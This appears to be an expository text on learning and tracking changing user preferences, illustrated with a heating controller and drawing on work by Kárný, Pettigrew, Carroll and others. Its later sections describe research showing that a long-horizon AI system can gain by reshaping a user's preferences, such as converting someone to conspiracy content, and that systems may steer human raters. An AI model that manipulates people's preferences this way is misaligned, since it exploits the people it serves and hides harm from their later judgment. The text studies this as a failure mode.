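Tuning the second controller's own settings from the user's satisfaction would take a third controller, then a fourth, and so on. Kárný and Siváková reduce the number of settings to tune before they end this regress. The second controller has no specified preference among changes, so it needs no weight between states and decisions. It uses the same ν as the basic controller. They recommend that the time between marks be at least as many steps as the basic controller plans ahead, so that the user judges the full effect of a change.

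The exact time between marks and the size of each change in w and ν still have to be set. They choose these values by judgement, and write that the regress is "cut by force" here. Their experiments don't always follow their recommendation. In the 2021 runs, the controller planned 100 steps ahead but prompted for a mark every ten steps.

The size of the changes to ν still matters, though they hope that the remaining settings will have little influence. Each change was 0.1 in the 2021 experiments and 0.3 in the later ones. Moving ν from 1 to 5, the value that worked for state 6, takes at least 14 marks with the larger change, or 140 of the 800 steps. With the smaller change it takes at least 40 marks, or 400 of the 500 steps in the earlier runs, so the user would see poor behaviour for most of the session.

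Kárný and Siváková propose to tune the remaining settings by how well the system's models predict what happens. This could end the regress, because prediction errors can be measured without asking the user anything. But a second controller can predict a strict user's marks perfectly when every mark is a 5, so accurate prediction doesn't ensure that the user is satisfied. So far, Kárný and Siváková have used step sizes that they judged to be good enough. They hope that progress on the regress will challenge a view they take from the economist Herbert Simon, that people look for options that are good enough because looking for the absolute best is unrealistic.

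## What happens when preferences change?

The controller that learns from school marks assumes that its user's reactions stay the same. Kárný and Siváková treat the effect of a parameter change on the mark as constant over time. But a householder who starts working from home in October may give bad marks to settings that earned good ones in September. The system then has to detect the change and decide how much of its earlier learning to keep. If its own behaviour caused the change, it also has to decide whether the new preferences should count. (The heating calculations are again illustrations.)

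### Four explanations for the same data

Suppose a householder has always chosen economy when it had a 70% chance of a comfortable night, and now chooses steady heating. At least four things could have happened:

| Explanation | Example | What the system should revise |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | A new baby makes cold nights matter more | Older answers get less weight |
| Noisy answer | The householder pressed the wrong button | Almost nothing |
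| Newly discovered preference | The first cold night was worse than expected | Answers from before that night get less weight |
| Changed environment | A window no longer closes properly | The environment model, but not the utilities |

Repeating the question on the same evening exposes most random errors. To test whether the environment has changed, the system can ask about a lottery with stated chances, which doesn't involve the window. If the householder still prefers a 70% chance of the best result to the middle one, their utilities are probably the same and their forecast has changed.

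It is harder to tell a discovered preference from a changed one, because both produce a lasting run of new answers. If the preference changed, the old answers were right at the time and may become right again when the baby is older, but if the householder has only now found out what a cold night is like, they were never a good guide. Siváková and Kárný expect users to make such discoveries as they watch the system at work.

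*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also reviews several ways in which preferences change. Some changes follow a person's age or circumstances and last for years. Others come and go with hunger or stress. People tend to reverse their plans as an immediate reward gets closer. For example, a householder may resolve every morning to save energy and turn up the heating every evening. A system that treated this as drift would revise its estimate twice a day, so it would do better to include the time of day in the utility function. Finally, choosing can change a preference, mostly when the preference was weak or uncertain.

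### Forgetting after a declared change

In the simplest case, the participant announces the change. In Kárný's method, the householder replaces the desired set α with a new set α̃, and the environment model stays the same. The model of the optimal strategy, s(d), is then out of date because the system learnt it by weighting past decisions by their chance of reaching α.

Kárný keeps part of that learning. Let f be the old posterior distribution over the unknown parameters θ of s(d), and f₀ the prior. The new distribution is

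f̃(θ) ∝ f(θ)^φ · f₀(θ)^(1−φ),

where the forgetting factor φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the system keeps everything, and at φ = 0 it returns to the prior. Kárný derives this form by looking for the distribution closest to the prior among those within a divergence k of the old posterior. The value of k would determine φ, but k depends on the two desired sets in too complex a way to calculate.

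When the system learns by counting, the rule averages the counts:

new count = φ · (old count) + (1 − φ) · (prior count).

If the old counts for two decisions are (2, 8), the prior counts are (1, 1) and φ is 0.5, the new counts are (1.5, 4.5). The probability of decision 2 falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Forgetting has a larger effect on later learning, because the total count is now 6 instead of 10. If the next update adds 1 to the count for decision 1, the probability of decision 2 falls to 0.64, compared with 0.73 without forgetting.

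Kárný chooses the φ that gives the new desired set the highest predicted probability:

Σ Pr(a is in α̃ | d) · s(d|φ), summed over all decisions d,

where s(d|φ) is the strategy model after forgetting. The table applies this to the same counts in two cases. In the first, decision 1 reaches the new set 60% of the time and decision 2 reaches it 30% of the time. In the second, these chances are swapped.

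| φ | Counts | Probability of decision 2 | New set reached, first case | New set reached, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 8) | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.540 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 4.5) | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The rule discards everything in the first case and keeps everything in the second. With counts, the best φ is always 0 or 1 unless all values tie, because the predicted probability is one linear function of φ divided by another and so either rises or falls over the whole range. The value 0.5 therefore illustrates the averaging but would never be the only best choice. This follows from Kárný's formulas, though he doesn't mention it. The selected φ can jump from 0 to 1 when the chances for the two decisions change by a single percentage point, although Kárný finds the rule plausible because the distribution changes smoothly with φ. The criterion also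 doesn't account for how much faster the system would learn with smaller counts.

Kárný describes this choice of φ as having "a bit of ad-hoc nature" and says experience with it is limited. Preferences don't change in his published simulation, so it doesn't test the rule. He lists a firmer justification of the forgetting factors among the main tasks for further research.

A system that has stored its data can do better by reweighting every past decision with the new desired set. Suppose the counts (2, 8) came from 20 uses of each decision, with chances of 5% and 35% of reaching the old set. In the first case above, the new weights give counts of 1 + 20 · 0.6 = 13 and 1 + 20 · 0.3 = 7. Decision 1 now has a probability of 0.65, while forgetting alone could not raise it above 0.50. Kárný mentions this option but notes that it takes considerable computation.

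He uses the same averaging for a changing environment, where the system can learn φ by Bayes' rule. It tries several values of φ and gives more weight to those whose forecasts best fit the observed temperatures. It can't do the same for preferences without regular measurement of what the participant wants.

### Tracking changes that nobody announces

If the householder doesn't report a change, the system needs a model of how preferences usually evolve. A *state-space model* treats the preference as a hidden quantity that moves over time and each answer as a noisy reading of it. For w, the weight on comfort, a simple version is

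wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + drift, and reading yₜ = wₜ + error,

where the drift has variance q and the error has variance r. The *Kalman filter* updates the estimate in two steps. It first adds q to the variance of its estimate, because w may have moved since the last reading. It then moves the estimate towards the new reading by a fraction equal to that variance divided by the variance plus r.

The assumed drift determines how quickly the system reacts. Suppose the typical error of a reading is 0.1 and w jumps from 0.45 to 0.65. The controller should switch from plan B to plan A once its estimate passes 5/9.

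| Assumed typical drift per evening | Weight on the newest reading | Readings before the switch to A | Typical error if w never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 8 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 76 | 0.007 |

*Dynamic Matrix Factorization* (2011) applies this kind of model to recommendations. It lets each user's tastes drift, models measurement noise separately from that drift, and assumes that the items change too slowly to matter. That last assumption resembles a fixed environment model, so any change in the items will appear as a change in the user's tastes. *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (2015) lets the drift rate vary over time and learns it from the data, so q need not be chosen in advance, although learning it is easier with millions of film ratings than with one householder's answers.

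Other models assume that a preference stays constant until it switches. Suppose the householder has long preferred B but now answers "A" every evening, and the system assumes that each answer is right 80% of the time. If the system also assumes a 1% chance of a switch on any evening, three such answers make a switch more likely than not. With a 0.1% chance, it takes five. Whether the same answers count as noise or as a changed preference can therefore depend on the chance of a switch that the system assumes.

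*Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time* (2017) models travel choices and lets the chance of a switch in preferences depend on observed facts about the traveller and the available options. A heating system could likewise treat a switch as more likely when someone moves in. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018) instead infers switches from the sequence of a person's choices, and reports accurate detection and recommendations on Spotify playlists. But a listener may change from dance music to piano because a party has ended, not because their tastes have changed.

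A third approach does not assume a rate of change. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) tests whether a person's choices fit one utility function up to some unknown time and the same function plus a linear term afterwards. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a change, and a version of the test for noisy data. Because the change must be linear, the test covers a householder who starts to value each extra degree more by a fixed amount, but not one who now wants exactly 18 degrees.

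*PREFER* (2026) used a simulated user to test two versions of a system that picks evidence for personalised summaries of reviews. The user's interest shifted at a constant rate from one aspect of a product to another over a fixed period. Both versions lagged behind this change because feedback arrived only after each summary. The version that picked evidence partly at random gradually shifted its weight to the new aspect, while the other recovered less well, probably because it explored too little. The test covered one smooth, artificial change, so it provides little evidence about how fast real preferences move.

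Efficient questioning can hide a change in the same way. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines *active learning*, which picks the comparisons likely to be most informative. Suppose error-free answers have narrowed w to between 0.44 and 0.46, and then w jumps to 0.65. The system keeps asking about values inside that range, and the householder keeps answering "higher". The range shrinks towards 0.46, so the system becomes more certain of a wrong value. Asking "A or B?" again from time to time would expose the mistake.

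The builder can also use repeated questions to check the assumed drift. In the model above, the average squared difference between two readings k evenings apart is 2r + kq. With an error of 0.1 and a drift of 0.01, this is 0.02 for two readings on the same evening and 0.03 for readings 100 evenings apart. The builder can compare these figures with the data, but telling them apart reliably takes roughly 100 independent pairs of each kind, far more than most householders would provide. Checking the forecast errors needs fewer readings. If the readings are above the forecast many times in a row, the assumed drift is too small. Neither check can distinguish a change of preference from a lasting change in how the householder interprets the question.

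### Whose preferences should count?

Even tracking preferences perfectly doesn't determine what to do when a decision changes the preferences the participant will use to judge it. Suppose only plans A and B are available, and the householder's weight on comfort is 0.6. The weight stays at 0.6 under plan A, but under plan B the householder gets used to cooler rooms during the first winter and the weight falls to 0.3.

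| Weight on comfort | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (now, and later under A) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 (later under B) | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Either way, the householder will later be glad of the choice, so "you'll be glad you did it" supports both plans equally.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes to treat a person's past, present and future selves like the members of a group and to combine their utilities. If uⱼ is the utility function of self j and βⱼ its weight, the combined utility is

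U(a) = Σ βⱼ · uⱼ(a), with the weights summing to 1.

The person then chooses the decision with the highest expected value of U, where a also records which future self the decision leads to. In the example, let β be the weight of the present self and 1 − β the weight of the later one. Plan A's combined utility is 0.62. Plan B's is 0.58β + 0.64(1 − β), which is higher only if β is below one third.

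In *Choosing for changing selves I*, a Cardiff University blog post, Pettigrew uses the example of becoming a parent to explain why a person's past and future selves matter. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some because their sacrifices put the person where they are now.

The proposal requires somebody to choose β, because the householder's answers don't determine it. It also requires a common scale for the selves' utilities, just as the two flatmates' utilities did. If the builder measures utility in euros saved, by dividing each function by 1 − w, plan A is worth 1.55. Plan B is worth 1.45 to the present self and 0.91 to the later one, so A is better at every β. The choice of scale therefore settles the decision here, whatever weights the selves are given.

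Past selves raise a further problem. Suppose the householder once had little money and put a weight of 0.3 on comfort. They now put a weight of 0.6 on it, and no plan would change that. If the system gives the past self more than about 15% of the total weight, it chooses plan B, although the householder now prefers A. Pettigrew's argument from sacrifice may justify this choice if the old preference was reasonable. The argument is much weaker if the householder has since discovered that the cold bothers them more than they expected.

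Giving weight to future selves can also favour options that change those selves. Pettigrew discusses this in a paper on *nudges*, ways of presenting options that steer people's choices. One test of a legitimate nudge is whether the person approves of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that someone may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew looks for a better test based on his combined utility. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he argues that theories of autonomy have hardly considered changes in values.

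### Systems that change what they measure

The same problem arises for a system that learns a person's preferences while its actions affect that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this as a decision process in which the system's actions can change the person's reward function. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

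The heating example works the same way with smaller numbers. Over two winters, plan A gives a total utility of 1.24 and plan B gives 1.22. Over four winters, the totals are 2.48 and 2.50, so a controller that plans that far ahead will choose plan B and get the householder used to the cold. For simple cases with two sets of preferences and a permanent change, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough planning period always makes the change worthwhile if the new preferences allow a higher average reward. Short planning periods aren't safe either, because they leave out delayed harm, such as the loss of a reader's trust after a misleading headline gets a click.

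Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could pursue and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
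| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
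| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

The last objective accepts a policy only if every possible set of preferences rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This keeps the flat on whichever heating plan it already has. If that is plan A, the present householder vetoes plan B, and if it is plan B, the householder who is used to the cold vetoes plan A.

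The comparison matters for elicitation because when the system asks its questions can decide which objective it pursues. Asking once and then acting on the answers is close to pursuing the initial objective, asking for ratings along the way is close to pursuing the real-time one, and asking for an overall judgment at the end is close to pursuing the final one. Asking again later doesn't solve the problem. After a winter on plan B, the householder will sincerely say that they prefer B, and the system will find no sign that anything went wrong. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about periodic retraining.

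Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows the person's preferences and how they change. In their view, this assumption strengthens the conclusion, because the conflict remains even with full knowledge. The examples don't show how often real systems change preferences, or by how much.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies intentional influence. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour, using an assumed model of how they compare. One such model assumes that people prefer the behaviour that collects more reward, while another assumes that they prefer the behaviour that comes closer to the best possible. Suppose a room reached 17 degrees on a night when 20 was possible, and 16 on a night when nothing higher was possible. The first model favours the 17-degree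 result and the second favours the 16-degree result. Telling the householder which standard to use can make their answers easier to interpret. The approach assumes that people already have a true reward function, so the influence should affect only how they express it. If they form their preferences while answering, it is doubtful that the influence can be limited in this way.

Kanwal and Tran go further and treat all elicitation as an intervention. They want designers to govern how systems influence preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and keep their ability to act for themselves. A heating system could follow this advice by asking the householder, before the first winter on plan B, whether they would be willing to get used to cooler rooms, and storing the answer. But this lets people veto changes that they might later have good reason to welcome. In another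 of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man called Charlie endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that keeps to his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.
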